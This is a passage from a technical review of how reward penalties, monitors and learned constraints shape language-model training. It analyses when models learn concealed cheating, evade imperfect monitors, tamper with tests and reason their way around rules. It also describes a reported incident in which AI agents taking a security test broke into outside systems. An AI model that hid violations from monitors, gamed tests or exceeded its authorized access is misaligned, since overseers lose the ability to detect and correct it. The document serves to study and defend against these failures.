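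They solve this by testing the constraint on the decisions the optimizer returns. They run the whole procedure on 300 new problems, check each solution with the accurate simulator, and accept a margin only if at most 19 solutions fail. With 95 percent confidence, this keeps the true failure rate below 12 percent for all accepted margins, even when they test 40 margins. On fresh problems, none of the 22 accepted margins they checked failed more than 5 percent of the time, while the 8 rejected ones failed 13 to 20 percent of the time.

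They also compared a correction fitted to errors at the solutions the optimizer returned with a box that kept solutions near the training data. At the largest of three cost budgets, the violation rates in the three simulations were 7, 8 and 10 percent with the fitted correction and 28, 26 and 20 percent with the box. Staying near the data helps, but the solutions the optimizer chooses still need to be checked.

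A developer could test a language-model filter the same way, by having people judge the answers that the full system returns at the intended N. The result would apply only to that setup, because a different reward model, a larger N or a new mix of prompts could change which answers the system selects.

### Training and adaptive search

The theorem about heavier tails assumes N independent samples from a fixed model, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, tree search or an agent that revises its answer after receiving a score. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify a filter's errors more, but don't prove or measure this.

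Reinforcement learning can raise the share of false passes among passing answers, because it makes high-reward answers more common, including high-reward false passes. Best-of-n sampling leaves that share unchanged however large the search is, because the model that writes the answers doesn't change. If each round of training doubled the odds of a false pass relative to a safe pass, a share of 2.5 percent would grow to 45 percent after five rounds and 96 percent after ten. The system would then return false passes at those rates even if it chose among passing answers at random.

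Training also moves the policy towards outputs where the learned models are less reliable. A KL penalty limits this movement, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the penalty's coefficient doesn't directly correspond to a level of risk, so a developer has to try many values and measure the failures each one produces. Penalizing detected violations during training can also shift the policy towards violations that the filter misses.

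## Does a larger penalty help when some violations go undetected?

A larger penalty helps if the detector catches the violation much more often than it flags honest work. A form of the violation that usually escapes detection usually keeps its full task reward, so a larger penalty can push training towards it. If the penalty is large enough to deter that form too, false alarms may reduce the reward for honest work by more than the violation would add.

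### The deterrence condition

Suppose a violation earns G more task reward than honest work, the detector catches it with probability p, and each detection costs the policy F. The average gain from the violation is then

G − pF

and reward optimization favors honest work only if pF is greater than G. With G = 10 and a 50 percent chance of detection, any penalty above 20 is enough. If the policy can commit the same violation in a form that the detector catches 1 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed 1,000. These thresholds grow in proportion to the task reward, as they do for any fixed weight.

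Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, take the rule from Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of law enforcement, which implies that inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. A fine can't take more than a person owns, but a developer can set a training penalty at any size. Gans and Holden show that with a large enough penalty, rare audits can deter every violation if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the developer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence for less than the violation is worth, no penalty is large enough, because the probability of detection can fall to zero.

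Their model assumes that the agent responds to the true average of a rare, severe penalty, but a training run has to estimate that average from samples. At a 1 percent detection rate, a batch of 100 hidden violations has a 37 percent chance of containing no detections. Training on a batch with no detections reinforces the violation.

False alarms put an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose the detector also flags 0.5 percent of honest outputs. The table gives the average reward for each behavior, relative to honest work with no penalty.

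| Penalty | Violation, 50% detected | Violation, 1% detected | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | −2.5 | 9.75 | −0.125 |
| 500 | −240 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | −5 |
| 3,000 | −1,490 | −20 | −15 |

A penalty of 25 removes the easily detected form and barely touches the hidden one. Even at 1,000 the hidden form still beats honest work, which now loses 5 to false alarms. If f is the false-alarm rate, honest work wins only when

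(p − f) F > G

which here means a penalty above 2,000. If the detector flags honest work as often as it flags the hidden violation, no penalty works.

With a penalty of 3,000, honest work is the best of the three options, but it loses an average of 15 per output. If the reward for the task is less than 15 per output and the detector never flags a policy that does nothing, doing nothing is better than working honestly. The simulated robots that hardly moved kept their penalties low in a similar way.

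### Average-cost limits

An average-cost limit has the same weakness, because an undetected violation adds nothing to the recorded cost. If each detection counts as a cost of 1, the limit is an average of 0.01 per output, and false alarms are ignored, the policy can commit the easily detected form of the violation on 2 percent of outputs or the hidden form on all of them. The hidden form earns 50 times as much extra reward within the same limit. The multiplier stops rising once the recorded cost reaches 0.01, so it may never get near 1,000.

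A limit of zero would rule out the hidden violation too. Recorded costs are never negative, so the multiplier could only rise, and it would eventually pass 1,000. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, honest work would also exceed a limit of zero. The multiplier would then grow without end, as it did when Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground. A workable limit therefore has to be above the false-alarm rate, but even a limit of 0.6 percent would let the policy commit the hidden violation on a fifth of its outputs and work honestly on the rest.

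### Hochberg's model of concealed cheating

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, studied an agent that can choose between open cheating, concealed cheating and honest work. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats the penalty as a selection pressure, like a pesticide that selects for resistant insects.

In the model, some tasks have no honest solution. Before any penalty, the agent earns 1 for completing a task, whether honestly or by cheating. Its payoff falls by e for honest work on a solvable task, by k for any attempt at cheating, and by a further h for concealing the attempt. As a penalty, the agent forfeits its reward if the monitor catches it cheating. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of penalty in training a coding model, where a judge examined solutions that passed the tests and gave successful hacks a reward of zero.

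In Hochberg's worked example, e is 0.05, k is 0.01 and h is 0.02. The monitor detects 90 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating.

| Behavior | Before the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 |

On tasks that the agent knows it can solve, the penalty makes the net reward for cheating lower than for honest work, even when the cheating is concealed. Before, it was slightly higher. This holds as long as honest effort reduces net reward by less than the combined reduction from cheating, concealing it and sometimes losing the reward, which is 0.13 in the example.

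On tasks with no honest solution, the alternative to cheating is to earn nothing. The penalty makes concealed cheating better than open cheating whenever

p_open − p_hidden > h

and concealed cheating stays better than giving up unless

p_hidden > 1 − h − k

In the example, the monitor would have to catch 97 percent of concealed cheating, and it catches 10.

The agent often can't be sure whether a task has a solution. If w is the probability that it doesn't, honest work yields (1 − w)(1 − e) on average, while concealed cheating yields 0.87 whether or not a solution exists. Cheating is better once w exceeds 8.4 percent. At 20 percent, honest work yields 0.76. An uncertain agent therefore also cheats on many tasks that it could have solved honestly.

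A developer watching the monitor would see steady improvement. In the simulated example, the share of episodes it flagged fell from 29 percent to 3 percent, while concealed cheating spread to every unsolvable task, which made up 30 percent of all tasks.

Hochberg also increases the penalty by adding a fine to the lost reward. The fine increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating, because open cheating is fined more often. If the monitor never flags honest behavior, the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward to make giving up better than concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it must be more than 17.4 times the reward, and honest work on a solvable task then earns about 0.03 on average instead of 0.95. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, no fine is enough, because the monitor flags honest behavior as often as concealed cheating.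 The developer can't work out the right fine from the monitor's flags, because they can't be used to tell how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

The detection rates and costs are illustrative, and the model holds them fixed. Nobody has measured them for a language model, so the conditions are more useful for showing what a penalty's effect depends on than for predicting how often real training will go wrong.

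### Withdrawing the reward and paying for honest reports

Developers can avoid the detection problem by removing the reward for cheating, whether or not the monitor catches it. Hochberg's example is a coding agent that can rewrite the tests it has to pass. The developer can make the test files read-only and score solutions on tests that the agent never sees. If these repairs remove every exploit the agent could gain from, cheating takes effort and gains it nothing, so it has no reason to conceal anything. In the deterrence condition, G falls to zero or below, so even a low detection rate is enough.

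The Beam developers used forfeiture and also took steps of this kind. They evaluated submitted code in a separate environment and removed material that could have exposed the reference solution. But developers mostly repair the flaws they know about, so a model can still earn reward by exploiting a flaw that no monitor or audit has found.

Hochberg's other alternative keeps the penalty and adds a reward r for reporting that a task can't be solved. The developer checks a share m of these reports and pays nothing for false ones, so a report earns on average

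r [1 − m(1 − w)]

In the example, r must be above 0.87, nearly the full reward for solving a task. If r is 1 and the developer checks 20 percent of reports, a false report on a task known to be solvable earns an average of 0.80, less than honest work. But concealed cheating is the best choice when the agent thinks the chance that a task is unsolvable is between 8.4 and 35 percent. Checking fewer reports shrinks that range, which disappears when the developer checks about 14 percent. If the developer checks less than 5 percent, the agent does best by reporting every task as unsolvable. More checking can therefore increase cheating, and the ideal rate again depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

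The timing of the report reward also matters. When Hochberg trained a small neural network with shared weights and added the penalty and the report reward together, half of 100 runs ended in concealed cheating, even though honest reports earned more reward. The network had almost stopped trying reports by the time they might have spread on unsolvable tasks, possibly because training on solvable tasks had discouraged reports in general. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly every run.

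Language models show a similar spillover in the opposite direction. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earned reward for reporting that a program was buggy. Updates from the buggy programs also changed its verdicts on correct ones, and when the reward for reports was too high, the model started calling correct programs buggy. On the code task, almost no reward setting made honesty rise from the start without this side effect.

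A developer can also use detections to control which parts of the network learn from a violation, instead of reducing its reward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that confines chosen capabilities to chosen parts of a network. A developer could send the updates from detected violations to a removable set of parameters and delete that set before releasing the model. Detected violations would keep their reward during training, so the policy would gain less by switching to hidden ones. But hidden violations would still update the remaining parameters, and the deletion would reduce them only if the removable set had learned most of what they rely on.

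### Unsolvable tasks in practice

A real incident resembles the case in which forfeiture fails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and Hochberg notes that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

According to Gans and Holden, the agents expected to be disqualified if an audit caught them, so they could lose at most the credit for the task. On a task with no honest solution, stopping also earned no credit, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. Gans and Holden conclude that the expected penalty was too small, and that fixing the grader in advance gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

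This explains the incentives during the test, but it doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught the models to hide. Hochberg is cautious about drawing that conclusion because the agents openly discussed tampering with records in their reasoning. OpenAI has since expanded its graders to reward agents for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. When its misalignment monitors flag a sample, OpenAI leaves the sample's training reward unchanged, because penalizing it might select for concealment.

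In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum, Metger and Bengio (2026) use the same incident to ask why a model that appears to understand a safety rule would break it. They analyze an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking the rule earns more reward even after penalties, training can favor treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. The agent may still know what the rule is for, but it has learned that its reward depends on the monitor's verdict, not on the rule's purpose.

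They argue that the same incentive can favor motivated reasoning, even if the reward never scores the reasoning itself. When a violation increases reward, training reinforces both the violation and the reasoning that led to it. Separate alignment training may not correct this, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. More task training could then make the agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

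Baum and colleagues accept that a better monitor can help, but they expect a contest in which a single miss could be disastrous once AI systems are capable enough. The weight this argument deserves depends on how much harm a miss would do. A coding model that occasionally cheats on a test does limited damage, so a 1 percent rate of concealed cheating might be tolerable. The argument is much stronger for attacks on real systems. It also concerns what reward optimization favors, and a training run may end long before it finds the behavior that earns the most reward.

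### Better detectors and moderate training

Experiments give some support to larger penalties when the detector stays accurate. *hacktrace* (2026) trained language models on coding tasks and compared a new cheating detector, which reads the model's internal activity, with a probe based on the model's own reports. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the share was 81 percent for the new detector and 53 percent for the probe. For both, it was between 30 and 39 percent at a weight of 1 and below 1 percent at a weight of 10.

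The low weights failed because, at a weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut could still score higher than an honest failure. The weight of 10 also raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from 5–8 percent to 20–26 percent, so the models weren't just replacing shortcuts with failures.

With Qwen3-14B, the same penalty weight cut cheating among passing solutions from 96 to 4 percent. After the model was trained against the detector, the detector still scored a random cheating attempt above a random honest one about 99 percent of the time, so the penalty had not taught the model to evade it. With a much narrower detector, built from only seven features, cheating rose back to 10.5 percent by step 120. GPT-5.4 judged which solutions were cheats, so these figures leave out any cheating it missed.

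Hochberg found a similar pattern in 295 published runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues. These runs rewarded 8- and 12-billion-parameter models for passing a visible coding test, and most also penalized them based on a probe meant to detect deception. The table counts runs in which the model's pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all the tests.

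| Penalty weight | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Larger penalties were associated with fewer large gaps. If they mainly produced concealment, we would expect more. The gap is an imperfect measure, though, because a model that fails every test has no gap. A low probe score was weak evidence of a small gap, since 75 of the 119 penalized runs with low scores had a gap above 10 points.

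Detector accuracy also affected the outcome of an experiment by Cundy and Gleave that Hochberg reviews. Models trained against a weak lie detector deceived in more than 85 percent of responses, while models trained against a more accurate one answered honestly. In an Anthropic experiment, penalizing blatant reward hacks with a classifier stopped both the hacks and the wider misbehavior that had resulted from them.

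The length of training also matters, because training can only reinforce behavior that the policy tries. In Hochberg's neural-network simulations, concealed cheating took over after about 270 updates when it started at a frequency of roughly 1 percent, and after about 2,150 when it started at 0.3 percent. When it started at 0.1 percent, it had not taken over in two of three runs after 20,000 updates. It took over much faster with a different optimizer, Adam, so a safe number of updates for one setup could be too many for another.

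Baker and colleagues saw the same dependence on training time in a reasoning model that lost reward when a monitor caught it cheating. After limited training the model was more capable and better aligned, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent. Stopping early can preserve the benefit, but developers can't use the training monitor to decide when to stop, because it flags less and less cheating in both phases.

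## What makes a learned constraint harder to exploit?

A learned constraint becomes harder to exploit when the developer keeps checking it against new labels on the policy's own outputs. Several easier remedies also help, but each addresses only a particular kind of error. For example, a confidence bound corrects for the small number of outputs sampled, but not for a cost model that scores those outputs incorrectly.

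Most of these remedies don't depend on the constraint, so they could also protect a reward that training maximizes.

| Source of failure | Remedy | As useful for an objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples to know the average cost | Confidence bound and held-out test | The test is; the bound needs a limit |
| Rare outputs with a very high learned cost | Constraint on the whole cost distribution | Yes, if the objective gives bad outputs extra weight |
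| Small errors near the threshold | Safety margin | No, an objective has no threshold |
| Errors that differ from model to model | Ensemble, or a discount for uncertainty | Yes |
| Large errors on outputs unusual for the reference policy | Limit on KL or χ² divergence | Yes |
| New errors that the policy finds during training | Retraining on the policy's outputs | Yes |

### Confidence bounds

Training estimates the average cost from a limited number of outputs, so a policy can appear to meet its limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a version of Safe RLHF called HC-RLHF:

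1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy to be helpful while keeping its mean cost plus K standard deviations within the limit.
3. Generate responses to the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the policy only if that bound is within the limit. Otherwise return nothing, and let the developer decide whether to fall back on the original model.

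The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = mean + t × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of test responses, and t depends mainly on the confidence level. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90 percent confidence, 400 responses give an upper bound of −0.18, so the policy passes. With the same mean and only 100 responses, the bound is +0.15 and the policy fails.

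The theorem guarantees that the procedure returns a policy over the limit at most 10 percent of the time. It assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The guarantee covers only one run of the procedure. If a developer trained and tested ten policies that were all over the limit, and each had a 10 percent chance of passing, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one passed.

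More importantly, HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the learned cost. If the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of −5, that response makes the policy look safer in both training and the test. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, so a cost of zero doesn't reliably separate safe responses from harmful ones, although the experiments use it that way.

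In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of held-out prompts. Zero failures in 30 is consistent with a failure rate below 10 percent, but because every policy passed, the trials don't show whether the test would reject one that was over the limit. In a second experiment, with one run for each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared one policy from each method on 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

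A stricter limit might explain much of that advantage. With the paper's settings (a batch of 64 and 4,000 test prompts), K would be about 0.69, so the mean cost would have to be 0.69 standard deviations below the limit during training, whereas Safe RLHF trains the policy to meet the limit. A comparison with a Safe RLHF policy trained to an equally low average cost would show whether the confidence bound adds anything beyond a stricter limit.

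The held-out test would be much more informative with human labels. If people judged 300 random test responses and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful responses would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, however poor the cost model was. The same check would work on a policy trained only to maximize a reward.

### Constraints on the whole cost distribution

To keep a low average from hiding a few very harmful outputs, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD, which compares the policy's learned costs with the reference policy's at every percentile. The aim is for the policy to have a lower cost at each one, from its best outputs to its worst. The actual constraint is weaker:

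average over percentiles of max(0, reference cost − policy cost) ≥ κ

Because the constraint takes the maximum of each improvement and zero, it ignores percentiles where the policy got worse. Suppose the reference policy gives ten responses, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9. A new policy gives nine with a cost of −13 and one with a cost of 50. The nine improvements of 12 points average 10.8 over the ten responses, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. The new policy's mean cost is −6.7, so it would fail an ordinary limit of −10 on the average. The paper states that its guarantee requires any worsening to disappear, which it says should happen as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

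Weighting the percentiles fixes the problem in this example. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth, which gives a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), requires the worst response to improve by at least 10 points. Other weightings rise more gradually towards the worst outputs. Training estimates the percentiles from samples, smooths the comparison so that it has a usable gradient, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier as Safe RLHF does.

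The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. The table shows how many responses the cost model classified as safe, and how often GPT-4o mini rated each policy's HarmBench response as less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's.

| Weighting | Safe according to the cost model | Less harmful on HarmBench | More harmful on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average cost) | 93% | – | – |
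| All percentiles equally | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Around one percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst outputs only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| Wang distortion | 96% | 25% | 26% |

Putting extra weight on the worst outputs usually helped. The paper reports that RAD consistently produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of its seven versions produced fewer. The version with the fewest safe responses according to the cost model did better than Safe RLHF according to the outside judge, because the two measure different things. Results also varied between seeds, sometimes by more than ten percentage points.

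RAD doesn't help with false passes, which are harmful outputs with a low learned cost, because its constraint concentrates on the outputs with the highest learned cost.

### Safety margins

The simplest protection against a cost or reward model's errors is a stricter threshold. In the five-output example, raising the per-output floor from 6.0 to 6.6 excludes D, a false pass with a score of 6.5, and the policy picks A instead.

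The margin also removes B, which the reward model scored correctly at 6.0. B has a task reward of 7, compared with 4 for A, so a developer who would have been happy with B loses 3 points of task reward. No margin removes E, which has the most inflated score.

A margin therefore protects against small errors near the threshold. It helps even less when the constraint is on an average. Raising the floor on the average from 6.0 to 6.6 changes the best policy from mostly D with some C to mostly D with a little E, and lowers the best policy's true value from 1.14 to 1.06.

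### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same output. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three common ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the constraint is a floor on reward, using the minimum means that an output passes only if every model's score meets the floor. Using the maximum has the same effect for a ceiling on cost.

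Suppose a second reward model agrees with the first on A, B, C and E but gives D a score of 3. With a floor of 6.0 on the lower of the two scores, D fails and B passes, so the policy picks B. This result is better than the one with the margin because the second model adds information about D. Adding the second model doesn't help if both models overrate D.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how often reward models share their errors. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but disagreed about the outputs that optimization produced, especially when their pretraining differed. On a summarization task, the summary that a single reward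 model picked from several candidates beat the original model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five raised this to 87.3 percent if its members shared their pretraining and 90 percent if they didn't.

Ensembles still missed errors that all their reward models shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list form, compared with about 8 percent in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual consistency, which leaves less to get wrong. In each case all the reward models gave the change higher scores, so requiring the lowest score to pass wouldn't have prevented it.

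Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, though the differences were mostly small. It also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. Otherwise, one model's 2 may be another's 7, and the lowest score would always come from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model so that its two scores for a comparison sum to roughly zero. Their experiments maximized the combined score, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

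Adding more models quickly stops helping if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this for J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ:

variance of the mean error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If each model's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.5σ². *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured correlations among nine language models acting as judges and found that they carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

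Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an output by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the output really were 3 points better, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* adds that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the biased reward.

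In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a very small model. They compared six rules for using the judges' scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement. The chosen answer was correct for 7.5 to 10.8 percent of problems, depending on the rule, and no rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The ensemble chose correct answers slightly more often than single judges did, and its scores overstated quality by less. Only 41 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so the test could do little to distinguish the rules.

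Requiring an output to pass every model also rejects more good outputs. If each of five models independently rejects 5 percent of good outputs, the ensemble rejects about 23 percent of them. An ensemble is therefore most useful when its members differ in training data and pretraining, and adding near-copies helps little.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Another approach reduces a reward's influence when the reward seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight in training as disagreement grows among several networks that predict future reward and among annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simulated environments with simulated annotators.

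The method assumes that the likely size of a reward's error is at most some increasing function of these disagreements. This assumption fails when the models and annotators all make the same mistake, because then they don't disagree.

A discount designed for a reward can also backfire when applied to a cost. Shrinking an uncertain estimate from 5 to 1 makes an output less attractive if the estimate is a reward, but makes it look safer if the estimate is a cost. In a constraint, uncertainty has to count against the output, so a developer should add it to a cost or subtract it from a score before applying the threshold. The resulting safety margin varies by output and is less restrictive than a fixed margin on outputs that the models agree about.

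### KL and χ² limits

Keeping the policy close to a reference policy limits how far training can move it towards outputs that the reward model misjudges, but how well this works depends on how closeness is measured. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a limit on KL divergence can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, with enormous errors on a few very rare outputs.

Two invented reward models show why. Each one is right about everything except a single bad output, and training makes that output more common.

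| Frequency under the reference policy | Overrated by | Frequency after training | Rise in mean score | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The second policy gains ten times as much learned score with a much smaller KL divergence. If a single reward model had an endless series of such outputs, each rarer and more overrated than the last, a policy could gain any amount of learned score within any KL limit while its outputs hardly improved. This is especially harmful under a constraint on the average score, because one inflated output in a hundred, as in the first row, allows all the others to score about 10 points lower.

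KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an output has become, while χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself. The same inequality that limited false passes during selection gives

rise in mean error ≤ √(χ² × variance of the error)

where the variance is measured under the reference policy. It is 1 for both reward models in the table, so the limits are 10 and 100, exactly the rises shown. Capping χ² at 100 would hold the rise to 10 in either case.

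Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan developed this idea for what they call correlated proxies. Let r be the correlation between learned score and true value on the reference policy's outputs, and measure both in standard deviations. The learned score is then r times the true value plus √(1 − r²) times an error unrelated to the true value. Since χ² limits the rise in the mean error,

rise in true value ≥ [rise in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

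Suppose r is 0.8 and the floor requires an average learned score one standard deviation above the reference policy's. If χ² is 1.5, this bound implies that the true value has risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. Once χ² passes about 2.8, the bound no longer rules out a fall in true value. A floor keeps the rise in score fixed while optimizing for the task increases χ², so the floor protects less unless the developer also limits χ².

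Laidlaw and colleagues found that the choice of divergence can improve a policy's performance in sequential tasks, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this idea by training a policy for the worst true reward compatible with an assumed correlation with the proxy. The developer has to supply that correlation, and the experiments searched over values from 0.1 to 0.9.

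The correlation r is hard to measure because it can depend on very rare outputs. People could judge 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs, but that sample would almost certainly miss an output that occurs once in a million. In the table, such an output accounts for all of the error, so a developer who relied on the sample would measure a perfect correlation and calculate the wrong bound.

A χ² limit also blocks good outputs that are rare. If a correct proof appears once in a million samples, a policy that produces it 1 percent of the time has a χ² of 100, the same as the first policy in the table. The limit on unsupported tokens in BSPO has a similar drawback.

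A policy's distance from the reference policy doesn't determine how much it exploits errors in the score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can concentrate a policy on an exploit that is already common, while a large change can move it toward outputs that are scored accurately. For example, an exploit can grow from 10 to 60 percent of outputs with a χ² divergence of only 2.8. Limits on distance work best against errors that are rare under the reference policy, and human judgments of ordinary samples are more likely to catch common ones.

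### Retraining the constraint model during training

To keep the cost model accurate as the policy changes, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, update it while the policy trains. Their method, PbCRL, starts with a cost model trained on comparisons and safety labels. At regular intervals during policy training, it then does the following:

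1. Collect a small batch of the current policy's behavior and have annotators label it.
2. Compare the share of unsafe cases that the cost model predicts with the share that the annotators report.
3. If the model predicts too few, require a larger gap between the costs of safe and unsafe cases. If it predicts too many, reduce the gap.
4. Retrain the cost model on the old and new labels together.

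The gap in step 3 addresses a weakness of models trained on comparisons. In many robot tasks, one collision leads to several more, so a few episodes have very high costs. A comparison shows that such an episode is worse than another but not how much worse, so the model tends to underestimate the average cost.

This was tested on simulated robots, where the true cost could be counted. The table shows that cost at the end of training for two tasks.

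| Constraint used in training | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.7 | 36.2 |
| Cost model from Safe RLHF | 27.0 | 41.9 |
| PbCRL without retraining | 22.7 | 37.5 |
| PbCRL with retraining | 18.5 | 34.9 |

The policy trained with Safe RLHF's cost model settled well above the true cost limits because the model underestimated the policy's violations. The gap brought the cost closer to the limit, and retraining brought it below. Task reward was slightly lower with retraining, at 23.4 instead of 24.8 on Goal and 3.2 instead of 3.8 on Push. Stricter thresholds for the Safe RLHF cost model also reduced the true cost on Goal, but PbCRL gave a better balance between cost and reward.

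The retrained version received more labels in total as well as labels on fresh outputs, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A third version, with the same number of extra labels on old data, would have separated them. The labels came from the simulator and contained no mistakes, whereas human labels would contain some. The difference on Push is also small compared with the variation between runs.

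The same idea works for an objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a hand-written reward and repeatedly ask people to compare the current policy's behavior with a reference policy's. They learn a correction from the answers and add it to the reward. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, their method tends to lower the score of the worse behavior instead of raising the score of the better one, because most exploits involve a reward that is too high. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons.

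Retraining isn't guaranteed to find every error, as the experiments with repeated rounds of RLHF showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. It also finds that a model's own judgments often can't replace external human preferences in this process.

A per-output constraint makes labeling easier because annotators only need to decide whether each output is acceptable. A reward used as an objective also has to rank the acceptable outputs correctly, up to the highest scores. With a constraint, the most useful outputs to check are those that pass it and have a high task reward, since training will favor them.
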